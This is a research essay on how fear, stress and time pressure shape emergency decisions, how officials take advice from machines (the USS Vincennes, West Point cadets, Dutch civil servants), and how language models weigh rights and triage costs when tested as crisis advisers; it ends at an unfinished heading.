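Jennifer Lerner, a psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University, and her colleagues ran an experiment on real fear after the September 11 attacks. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, who answered from home in November 2001. *Security Perception* (Schneier, 2008) reproduces Lerner's account of the method. Her team first found news footage of the attacks that frightened people and other footage that angered them. The clips added to strong feelings that participants already had about the attacks.

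Lerner and colleagues (2003) found in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* that fear raised people's estimates of the risk and their plans for precautions, while anger lowered both. The same pattern appeared in people who were more fearful or angry to begin with. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), angry people supported tougher policies than frightened people did, such as deporting foreigners without valid visas, even though they thought another attack less likely.

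Baruch Fischhoff, a co-author of the first study, warned in a follow-up covered by Medical News Today (2005) that angry people may exaggerate the chance that anti-terrorism programmes will succeed. Anger makes the threat look less likely, which counts against the city acting, but it may also make the measure look more effective, which counts in favour.

Almost everybody overestimated the danger of terrorism after the September 11 attacks. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that people put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. For the lower figure to be right, attacks would have had to affect about 57 million Americans within a year. Fischhoff and colleagues found that living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center was related to people's estimates of terrorist risks but not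 to their estimates of everyday risks such as other violent crime. The September 11 attacks seem to have made people more afraid of terrorism in particular rather than more pessimistic in general.

Nobody can repeat that experiment without another attack on the same scale, but others have checked the laboratory work behind its theory. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that frightened people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people did the reverse. Lu, Efendic and Feldman, in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of those experiments with 780 Americans recruited online. The predicted link held for people's general optimism about risk, for pleasant events and for ambiguous ones, but not for unpleasant events or for choices between risky options. The editor's assessment of the replication,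 Chambers (2024), is titled *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*. Emergencies consist of unpleasant events and risky choices, so the theory did worst in the situations most relevant to officials.

Alempaki and coauthors had more than 1,900 participants think about good or bad experiences before taking risks, and found no systematic effect on how much risk they took. People who felt better did take more risk, but the results did not show a special role for fear. The broadest summary, *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020), did find an effect. It combined 68 samples with 9,544 people, some of them patients with anxiety disorders. Fear went with less risk-taking and higher estimates of danger, with an average correlation of 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The effect was stronger when people played for something tangible,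 such as money. Results varied widely, and some studies found that frightened people took more risks.

### Stress, haste and the options nobody looks at

Giora Keinan (1987) gave 101 undergraduates decision problems on a computer and led some of them to expect electric shocks. The students under threat more often answered before they had looked at all the options, and they looked through them in a less orderly way. It made no difference whether they could control the threat. The more disorderly the search, the more often the answer was wrong. The students cut their search short even though they had no time limit.

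This directly threatens the legal test of necessity, because an official who settles on the first adequate option may never consider a milder one, such as the voluntary tracing app. Keinan's participants were students solving puzzles with known answers, but they felt threatened while solving them.

Starcke and Brand (2016) combined 32 later experiments on stress, with 1,829 participants. Stressed people made slightly worse decisions, by about 0.17 standard deviations, and were more inclined to seek rewards and take risks. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that fear makes people cautious. One possible explanation is that laboratory experiments often cause stress using public speaking or mental arithmetic, which can fluster people without making them afraid of the choice they face.

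Kirchler and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of time pressure by giving more than 1,700 people in three countries choices between gambles and sure amounts of money. Some had to answer within seven seconds, and others had to wait before answering. Hurried people gambled less when they stood to gain and more when they stood to lose, and the result for losses was firmer. In an emergency, officials mostly choose between losses. Closing schools is a certain loss, while waiting is a gamble that may lead to no loss or a much larger one. If the finding carries over, time pressure could make officials too willing to wait. But the experiment involved small sums and no danger, and its seven-second limit was far shorter than a crisis meeting, which can last for hours.

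Stress did not seem to impair officials' decisions in one experiment. In *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?*, Akinola describes putting 81 police officers through an exercise meant to raise their cortisol, a stress hormone. The officers then decided in a simulation whether to shoot armed and unarmed men, some Black and some white. Those whose cortisol rose most made fewer errors, particularly with armed Black men, whom stereotypes portray as the most threatening. The experiment compared officers who had all gone through the same exercise, so those with stronger cortisol responses may have differed in other ways. Spotting a gun is also a trained skill with a right answer, and the officers did not have to weigh anything against the threat.

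### Trading rights for safety

In spring 2002, Viscusi and Zeckhauser surveyed about 95 Harvard law students, whom they expected to care more than most people about civil liberties (*Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, 2003). They asked whether airports should single out passengers who fitted a terrorist profile that included race and national origin, if screening everyone instead would mean longer queues. Among the half who were told that they would not fit the profile, 45% favoured profiling if it saved 10 minutes and 74% if it saved an hour.

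Both options screened for terrorists, so these students were giving up other people's equal treatment mainly to save time. The rest of the students learned that they would be singled out, and their support stayed between 50% and 56% however long the delay. In that group, about two thirds of white students accepted profiling, but only between a quarter and three eighths of the 16 nonwhite students did. On a separate question, 36% of students overall agreed with letting the authorities read mail and tap phones in secret to prevent terrorism, including 41% of white students and 18% of nonwhite students.

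The students' estimates of the danger had no detectable effect on whether they accepted profiling. This could be probability neglect, but it could also be because the question never stated that profiling would catch more terrorists. The estimates were also unreliable. The median student guessed that foreign terrorists would kill about 76 people in attacks on planes in the next year. In another group, the median guess for terrorist attacks of every kind was 100, and the difference was not statistically significant. An AI adviser that asks an official for a probability should therefore also ask about a wider or narrower version of the threat, to see whether the answer changes as it should.

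Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger study during Covid-19, when people had good reason to be afraid. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* draws on about 550,000 survey responses from the public in 15 countries, collected between March 2020 and January 2021. At the start, 77% of respondents were willing to give up some of their rights to protect society's health. The share was above 80% in China, about 61% in the United States and 42% in Japan.

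People with the least power were the least willing to give up rights. The poorest quarter were 14 percentage points less willing than the richest quarter, people without a degree were 7 points less willing than graduates, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. South Koreans who had fled the North, or whose close relatives had, were also less willing than other South Koreans. Alsan and colleagues suggest that Black Americans were more reluctant because of their long struggle for equal rights and their lack of other means of political influence. The pandemic hit Black communities in the United States harder than most, yet Black respondents wanted to keep more of their rights, which complicates the idea that comfortable people defend liberty at the expense of people in danger.

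To test whether fear caused the willingness, the researchers compared the same regions in weeks with more and fewer deaths, adjusting for lockdowns and other policies. They also ran an experiment outside China that showed a random half of participants pictures of overwhelmed hospitals and an explanation of exponential growth. The table shows how much more willing people became for each one-standard-deviation rise in worry about health, roughly the gap between an average person and someone more worried than five people in six.

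| Willing to | Effect in weeks with more local deaths | Effect in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Give up own rights | 10.5 points | 16 points |
| Relax privacy protections | 12.9 points | 20.3 points |
| Let the government control the media | 17.4 points | 21.1 points |
| Suspend democratic procedures | 22.9 points | 13.8 points |

The 16-point figure is a projection to a much larger increase in worry than the experiment produced. The pictures and explanation raised worry by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, which made people roughly two points more willing to give up their rights. The effect extended beyond opinions, since more worried people were also more likely to ask for a link to a contact-tracing app.

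Fear did not make people in the experiment accept every kind of restriction. It had no clear effect on support for closing borders, telling people to stay at home or arresting those who went out, or on willingness to put up with school closures. In the invented city, frightened residents might therefore become readier to accept phone tracking but no readier to close the schools. Officials would then be wrong to treat support for a package of both measures as support for each.

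### Costs that nobody mentions

People can also overlook a cost when they are calm. *Opportunity cost neglect* means failing to consider what else the money, time or freedom could have been used for. Frederick and colleagues (2009) asked students whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99, and 75% said yes. When the other option mentioned keeping the money for other purchases, 55% said yes. In another experiment, the reminder cut the share from 73% to 37%. The students already knew that unspent money can buy something else, but many did not think of it until reminded.

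Later researchers found a much smaller effect. A meta-analysis of 39 experiments with 12,093 participants put the average at 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.16 without the original experiments, whose results stood out from the rest. With an effect of 0.16, if half of a group would buy something without a reminder, about 43% would buy it with one. Nearly all the choices were hypothetical, and more than half of the experiments were about consumer goods. Some people may even overvalue the alternative. In one study, older people were more likely to buy when researchers reminded them what else they could do with the money.

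Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, asked 957 members of the Swedish public and international experts on setting priorities in health care to act as policymakers and decide whether to fund a public health programme. Participants were six to ten percentage points less likely to fund it when explicitly reminded of the alternative use of the money. An unpublished study by the same two researchers found no such effect for more specific rationing decisions. These experts are the closest that this line of research comes to officials, but they were deciding about an imaginary budget without time pressure.

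The experts also put health ahead of cost in a way that contradicted their own judgements. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) first asked participants at what point a safer, more expensive treatment and a riskier, cheaper one would be equally good. Participants who then chose between the two should have picked each about half the time, but members of the public chose the safer treatment in 92% of cases and the experts in 84%. People seem to favour whichever feature is easiest to defend, which in an emergency would usually be the lives saved in the short term. In *The psychology of opportunity costs*, Tinghög describes the same habit in real health care, where decision-makers rarely discuss openly what else the money for patient safety could do.

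Most of these reminders were about money. Aharoni and colleagues (2018) told students what a prison sentence would cost the state, and the students recommended less punishment. That study came closer to liberty, but its reminder covered the cost to taxpayers and left out what the prisoner loses. A reminder about liberty itself can also have an effect. In *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, a study of 8,206 people in five Western democracies, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues told some participants how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain Covid-19. Those participants became less willing to give up rights and more worried that the loss would last, but they did not become more supportive of democratic procedures in general. The participants were members of the public in a real pandemic. Separate trials have tested displays that show such costs to policymakers.

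### Cautious about the threat, careless about the remedy

"Fear makes people cautious" has a clear meaning when one option in a gamble is safe. The city has no safe option, because closing the schools means lost lessons and keeping them open risks more infection. A frightened person will probably be careful about whatever is frightening, and the experiments give several reasons to expect less care about everything else.

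Alsan and colleagues asked people in their control group how many of every 100 Covid-19 deaths phone tracking would have to prevent before they would support it. The average answer was 55 if the government tracked everyone and 49 if it tracked only people who had tested positive. These figures were 14 and 11 lower, respectively, for each standard deviation of extra worry, so more worried people would accept less effective tracking.

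One explanation is that people who see a measure's benefits as large tend to see its harms as small. Efendic (2021), in *Risky therefore not beneficial*, repeated an older experiment in which people read about the benefits or risks of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high judged the risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks, but reading that the benefits were low did not make the risks seem higher. The participants were ordinary volunteers with nothing to fear, but a chart of lives saved could affect officials in the same way, making phone tracking look less intrusive.

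Accepting a less effective remedy can be reasonable. Under the threshold formula, a larger or more likely loss from an outbreak justifies a measure that prevents a smaller share of it. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, so some participants who saw the explanation of it may have corrected a mistake. Alsan and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate a change in how dangerous people think the disease is from a change in how much danger they will tolerate before giving up a right. If fear only makes the disease seem more dangerous, an adviser can help by giving a better estimate of the probability. If fear also makes people care less about the right, the adviser has to show the loss of liberty as well.

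Findings also conflict over whether threat makes people harsher. In Lerner's experiment, frightened Americans preferred milder policies than angry ones did. Gordon and Arian, in *Threat and decision making*, used opinion surveys, mainly from Israel, where the threat was real and had lasted for decades. The more threatened people felt, the more they favoured policies that would prolong or intensify the conflict, and when threat was high, emotion outweighed reasoning. Surveys cannot show whether feeling threatened caused these preferences, since people who want a hard line may also report more threat. Feeling threatened by an enemy can also include considerable anger, which Lerner's experiment separated from fear.

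Between March and mid-June 2020, as COVID-19 cases dropped and people worried less about their health, their willingness to give up rights fell by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation. Alsan and colleagues conclude that governments need safeguards to ensure that they lift restrictions after a crisis.

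## Experiments on how officials take advice from machines

Most participants in the experiments on fear and haste chose without an adviser. An official with an AI adviser has to combine its advice with their own judgment, and people can do this badly in several ways.

*Automation bias* is following a machine's advice when available evidence shows it to be wrong (an error of commission), or missing a problem because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. *Selective adherence* is following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what the person already believes.

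All of these could happen in the invented city. The officials make an error of commission if they follow the adviser's recommendation to order compulsory phone tracking although the lawyer has shown them that a voluntary app would work as well. They make an error of omission if the adviser never mentions what will happen to the phone records and nobody asks. A mayor who dismisses a correct warning of a severe outbreak, believing that computers always exaggerate, shows algorithm aversion. A health director who wanted the closure all along adheres selectively by accepting the adviser's case forecast but dismissing its estimate of lost schooling.

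### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the ship opened fire on the boats at 9.43 in the morning, and Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus running 27 minutes late, took off four minutes later. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

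The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the airliner correctly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* cites press reports that the military inquiry found no fault in the radar, and that the ship's records showed the aircraft climbing and flying much more slowly than the crew thought. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the shootdown to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. In their account, the system identified a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, replaced its output with their own wrong judgement.

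Shortly before firing on the airliner, Captain Will Rogers asked for an update on the aircraft by its computer track number, 4474. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* explains that Aegis had by then reassigned the airliner to another ship's track number and given 4474 to a US Navy jet, which was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers therefore heard that the aircraft was descending, but the report described the Navy jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines this swap as a possible reason for the confusion. If the swap did mislead him, part of the error was trusting a machine's label too much.

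The swap cannot explain the whole decision. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the report of a descent came after Rogers had permission to fire, and only 20 to 30 seconds before he fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The crew already expected an attack, and they seem to have believed the signs that fitted one and overlooked the rest, which is close to selective adherence. Historians can argue over these labels with some confidence because the flight path is on record and everybody agrees which reading was right.

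### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

Kahn and colleagues studied how future officers treat a machine's advice. The question had become pressing by the time they published, because the American military was using AI decision support in its war against Iran. In May 2025 a course director at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, emailed 529 cadets, and 236 took part in exchange for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from an earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university.

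The participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They had five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. Then they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some of the features partly or completely hidden.

After each answer, a "team member" usually offered a recommendation. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its recommendation was right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

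On average, cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and civilians 11.6%. The paper's summary statistics give rates about twice as high, 14% and 23%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets switched much less often than civilians.

The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. They switched almost as often when the adviser was described as human (6.1%) as when it was described as an AI (6.5%). Neither description had a significant effect on the civilians.

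Switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. To count mistakes, Kahn and colleagues looked at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians (1,592 rounds) | Cadets (516 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice (automation bias) | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not follow right advice (algorithm aversion) | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
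| Followed right advice or rejected wrong advice | 731 (45.9%) | 267 (51.7%) |

The first row understates how often people followed bad advice, because its totals include rounds in which the advice was good. When the researchers analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task and knowledge of AI, they estimated that 18.2% of civilians (range 15.0 to 21.3%) and 8.3% of cadets (4.4 to 12.1%) would follow it. The ranges do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

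The second row is harder to believe. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But the totals in the table almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which participants received any AI advice, including advice that agreed with their first answer. If all those rounds were counted, someone who was right from the start, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would be recorded as failing to follow correct advice. The 45% is therefore probably an upper limit. The researchers also note that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. I would disregard the comparison between the two rows and take from the experiment mainly that cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians.

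The researchers cautiously credit military education, including West Point's teaching about AI, but the groups differed in other ways. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to defer to an adviser. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups. No adjustment could account for the three years between the surveys, or for any extra effort the cadets made because the task resembles their future work.

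The civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024), which gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, and that more knowledge corrects this.

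Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, so the expert end of this curve is based on few people. The curve also counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures readiness to take advice more than bias. Still, an official who has used a chatbot for a few months may well be near its peak. Respondents who had done badly during practice also switched more often, which is a reason to expect an official facing a disease for the first time to defer.

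### Advice that fits what officials already think

Three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 and run before chatbots were in everyday use in government offices, tested automation bias and selective adherence in public administration. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

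In the second experiment, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again the source of the prediction made no significant difference. But this pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the design with civil servants. In a recent scandal, the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families, many from immigrant backgrounds, of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to resist selective adherence.

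Dutch police officers showed a milder tendency to favour advice they agreed with. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 officers short descriptions of crimes, with recommendations from a mock AI system on where to intercept the suspects. After a cash-machine robbery, for instance, the system recommended either a spot near the motorway, where officers expect robbers to flee, or one that made less sense to them. On a scale from 1 to 7, officers rated their trust in advice that matched their professional judgement at about 5.3. They rated advice that contradicted it at 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, but the effect of explanations was not statistically significant. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

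This need not be a bias. An officer who knows how robbers escape should be suspicious of a system that sends him the other way, and the crimes were invented, so no correct answer could show which of them was right. But when the officer's hunch is wrong, he will accept the same mistake from a machine without checking it. In *even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, explanations that combined text and images raised retired police officers' trust in a crime-prediction tool without improving their decisions.

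Emergency officials seem to respond in the same way. In an experiment with 322 Chinese emergency officials, a match between an AI system's reasoning and their own had a strong positive effect on whether they would adopt its recommendations.

All of these were hypothetical cases. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied real ones by giving caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed. The agencies wanted caseworkers to put more effort into people at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers revised their beliefs and changed their behaviour, but not in the way the agencies intended.

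### Haste and high stakes

People under stress stop searching for options early, as Keinan's students did, and a machine's recommendation makes it easier to stop. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology specialists assessed tissue images with help from AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the average weight they gave the advice was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The rise was small, and giving more weight to advice is an error only if the advice is bad. Specialists who were confident in their own ability relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more.

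In *Offloading Score* (2026), other researchers consider it well established that time pressure increases reliance on AI, and they use this effect to validate a new measure of reliance. They reason that a sound measure should give higher scores to programmers who have one hour for a task than to those who have four.

By contrast, an earlier experiment cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, found that people were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, a study of American ambulance crews, review research that may help to reconcile these findings. In that research, people relied more on the AI's suggestion if they had little time to look at the problem before the suggestion appeared, but evaluated it better and followed it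 less blindly if they had enough time afterwards.

One explanation is that hurried people stay with the first answer they get. If so, a health director who opens the AI adviser before reading the hospital reports would lean towards its view, while a mayor who has already told reporters that the schools will stay open would lean towards his own. Under time pressure, people responded faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before making a decision rather than after. A paramedic may need the seconds this saves, but a city with all afternoon to decide could ask each official for a written view before anyone sees the AI's.

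*Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that participants who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong AI advice but also more likely to reject right advice. Participants facing higher stakes took longer, yet they tended to defer to wrong advice more often than those facing lower stakes, though this difference was not statistically significant. An official who takes longer over a decision because lives depend on it may therefore gain less from the extra thought than a calmer official would.

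### From aircraft to curfews

A mayor who consults an AI adviser about a night-time curfew is in some ways like a cadet. Both have a first impression, receive a recommendation without seeing how it was produced, and have less time than they would like. Part of the mayor's problem also has a right answer, since the outbreak will turn out to be severe or mild.

The resemblance ends when the mayor has to judge whether the curfew is worth imposing. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their count of mistakes because participants could not see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. A curfew decision is like those rounds, because the mayor has no picture guide to how much an evening at liberty is worth, and even afterwards nobody can observe what would have happened without the curfew. Cadets also learned from five practice rounds how good they were at the task, whereas a mayor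 may never have imposed a curfew before.

The cadets' best habit was trusting a well-tested adviser more than an untested one, but the same habit could mislead a mayor. It makes sense for aircraft, where a test can show how often the adviser is right. A city's AI adviser may have passed years of tests as a forecaster of hospital admissions, but those tests provide no evidence about how it implicitly weighs liberty against illness. An official who hears that the adviser is "extensively tested" may trust its recommendations as much as its forecasts, though only the forecasts have been tested.

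Officials also rarely decide alone. In a committee, somebody may spot an error that one hurried person would miss, or everyone may defer to the one colleague who can see the machine's advice. The aircraft experiments don't show which is more likely, because participants answered individually, in seconds and with nothing at stake.

### Costs on and off the screen

The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants always received advice before they had a chance to correct an answer. The evidence on omission comes mainly from studies of people who monitor machines. Hou and colleagues cite research showing that operators who watch an automated system notice its failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves, because their attention drifts. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues similarly found that volunteers using an automated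 aid in a simulated flight task missed events that the aid had failed to flag.

Officials are probably less likely to notice that an adviser has left out a cost than that a machine has failed, because no alarm or dial reveals the omission and a table with a missing row still looks complete. Even calm shoppers often forget what else their money could buy until somebody reminds them. Officials will therefore seldom add the missing cost themselves, although nobody has tested this on a committee in an emergency.

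In the invented city, leaving out liberty costs and long-run costs lowered the threshold for action from an 8% chance of a severe outbreak to 2%. Officials who see only the direct cost will therefore act at a 5% chance, believing they have weighed the costs.

Showing the missing figure may not settle the disagreement either. Suppose the lawyer, who opposed the measures from the start, seizes on the figure, and the health director, who wanted them, dismisses it as guesswork. The lawyer then works with a threshold of 8% and the health director with one of 2%, so at 5% they still disagree. Only colleagues who have not yet made up their minds would use the figure as the adviser's designers intended. How often this happens is uncertain, since the police officers' preference for agreeable advice was modest and the Dutch civil servants showed no selective adherence. But the possibility gives designers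 a reason to present the costs before officials have taken sides.

Advice can also omit the cost of waiting, as the Treasury's briefing on the circuit breaker did, and an official who already dislikes lockdowns has little reason to ask for it. If an adviser supplied an estimate, the officials most inclined to delay might be the ones to discount it.

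## Tests of language models as crisis advisers

In the experiments on cadets and police officers, researchers chose the machine's recommendations, but a language model that a city consults produces its own, based on an implicit weighting that the officials have never seen. Researchers can study that weighting by giving a model many invented cases and checking which details change its answers. They have done this for restrictions on rights, emergency medicine and war, but not for a city deciding whether to close its schools and track phones.

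### Which rights the models gave up

For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 write six short scenarios for each of 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In each scenario, a government restricts the right in question. Three of the six restrictions were mild and three severe, and each set of three had one scenario in ordinary times, one during civil unrest and one after a natural disaster. The researchers then machine-translated the 144 scenarios into seven other languages. In one scenario, a hurricane has wrecked much of a country, and the government puts cameras in its shelters, makes residents wear wristbands that record their movements, and searches their phones, citing health and order.

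The researchers asked eleven models whether each action was acceptable and let them answer in a paragraph. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

Most models rejected severe restrictions in ordinary times. They accepted them somewhat more readily during civil unrest, and much more readily after a natural disaster. But the models were more willing to accept mild restrictions in ordinary times than during unrest.

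The rise after a disaster may be justified, since the law also permits more in an emergency. GPT-4.1 wrote a new story for each setting, and the disaster stories may have contained better reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "emergency". The published examples give the government's justification but no probability of harm and no milder alternative, so a model had little basis for judging whether a restriction was necessary or proportionate.

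All the models gave up economic, social and cultural rights more readily than civil and political ones. They gave up property, freedom of movement and education most easily, and protected freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and recognition before the law most strongly. Part of this ranking agrees with international law, which forbids torture in any emergency but lets states limit movement. The low ranking of education is more worrying, because an adviser that gives it up easily would tend to repeat the omission that the Covid-19 Inquiry criticised.

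### Format, language and persona

When the researchers asked for a bare number from 1 to 5 instead of a paragraph, some models gave a noticeably different spread of answers. To find out which format came closer to human judgement, four computer science students rated 20 of the scenarios, and their ratings averaged 2.86. Nine of the eleven models gave paragraph answers that differed significantly from the students' ratings, and eight of those nine accepted restrictions more readily than the students did. No model's bare numbers differed significantly from the students' ratings, but the average gap was almost as large for the numbers (0.22 points) as for the paragraphs (0.29), so the comparison may have been too weak to detect a difference. The students are also a poor standard for human judgement, since one strongly endorsed 8 of the 20 actions and another strongly endorsed none.

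Most models were more willing to accept restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5, the oldest of them, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Faulty translation may explain some of the difference. The published Chinese version of the hurricane scenario uses a word for political authority where "power" in the English means electricity. Even so, a government that consults the same model in two official languages could get different advice.

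Instructions had a much larger effect. Samway and colleagues added one sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions an organisation gives a model, which users usually can't see. The sentence described the model as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average gap between the two versions was 3.1 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3, one of the models least supportive of restrictions without a persona, scored close to 5 as a defender of authority. With the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 2.4 in English, but its score shifted much more in other languages.

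It is partly useful that language models are easy to steer. The invented city's officials could ask for the best case for phone tracking, then the best case against it, and read both. Steering is dangerous when the officials don't know about the instruction. If an interior ministry bought an AI adviser for the whole country and the supplier had instructed it to put public safety first, a city's lawyer would see only a confident paragraph in favour of tracking.

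The scores are rough. Two graduate students checked the AI judge by scoring 100 answers themselves. They gave the same score 56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge matched one student on 80% of the answers and the other on 62%, so it did about as well as a second person. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a gap of three points is far too large for scoring errors to explain. The researchers ran the models between June and October 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, so the ranking is out of date, and later tests are needed to find out whether the sensitivity to wording remains.

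### Recovering a cost ratio from a model's answers

Yamin and colleagues worked on hospital triage, where two mistakes are possible. A model can keep a patient at home who needs emergency care, or send one to hospital who doesn't. The researchers recovered the cost ratio that a model applies to these mistakes in four steps, without looking inside it:

1. They described a patient and asked for the probability that this person needed emergency care. The question didn't mention costs or a decision.
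2. In a separate conversation with the same description, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no.
3. They repeated this for 1,248 case descriptions and estimated the probability at which the model's answers changed from no to yes. Because the change is never perfectly sharp, they fitted a statistical curve to find the probability that best explained all the decisions.
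4. They converted that probability into a cost ratio. A threshold t equals 1/(1 + r), so r is (1 − t)/t.

A model that starts sending patients to hospital at a 20% probability of an emergency behaves as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as a needless visit. If it waits until 50%, it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations matters, because a model that has just recommended the hospital might give a higher probability to match. For most models, a single threshold accounted for between 80% and 100% of the decisions, so the ratio implied by that threshold is a fair summary of what they did.

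The researchers tested six models, each at three settings for how much it reasons before answering. When the prompt gave no priorities, all 18 combinations leaned towards avoiding missed emergencies, but the strength of this leaning varied widely and changed with the reasoning setting. A hospital that switched to a cheaper setting could therefore change its policy on missed emergencies without anyone having decided to.

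### The health tool that missed half the emergencies

Yamin and colleagues were responding to an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI released in early 2026. In that test, the service caught only 48% of clear emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. On the same cases, four general models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

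GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service, seems to have known enough medicine to rank the cases well. Given one emergency and one non-emergency picked at random, it would nearly always rate the emergency as more likely to be one. Telling the model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless visits. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the failure came from how the model weighed missed emergencies against needless visits.

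Their own results show that this can't be the whole explanation, because even at the same rate of false alarms, the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities implied it should. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the service's standing instructions or safeguards, and the version in the original test is no longer available.

The 48% may also depend on how the researchers asked the question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave the original test's reference prompts to six models, which missed 17% of the emergencies. All the misses came from one asthma case described only by its symptoms, and a clinician who reviewed it doubted that "emergency" was the only defensible label. The same six models missed about 50% when the questions were in patients' language, the answers were in free prose, and the scoring counted "get seen today,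 and go to the emergency department if X happens" as a miss. An official might find such conditional advice more useful than a yes or a no. A city that tests an adviser with multiple-choice questions and then uses it in conversation will not know how often the adviser misses an emergency.

### Stating the ratio in words

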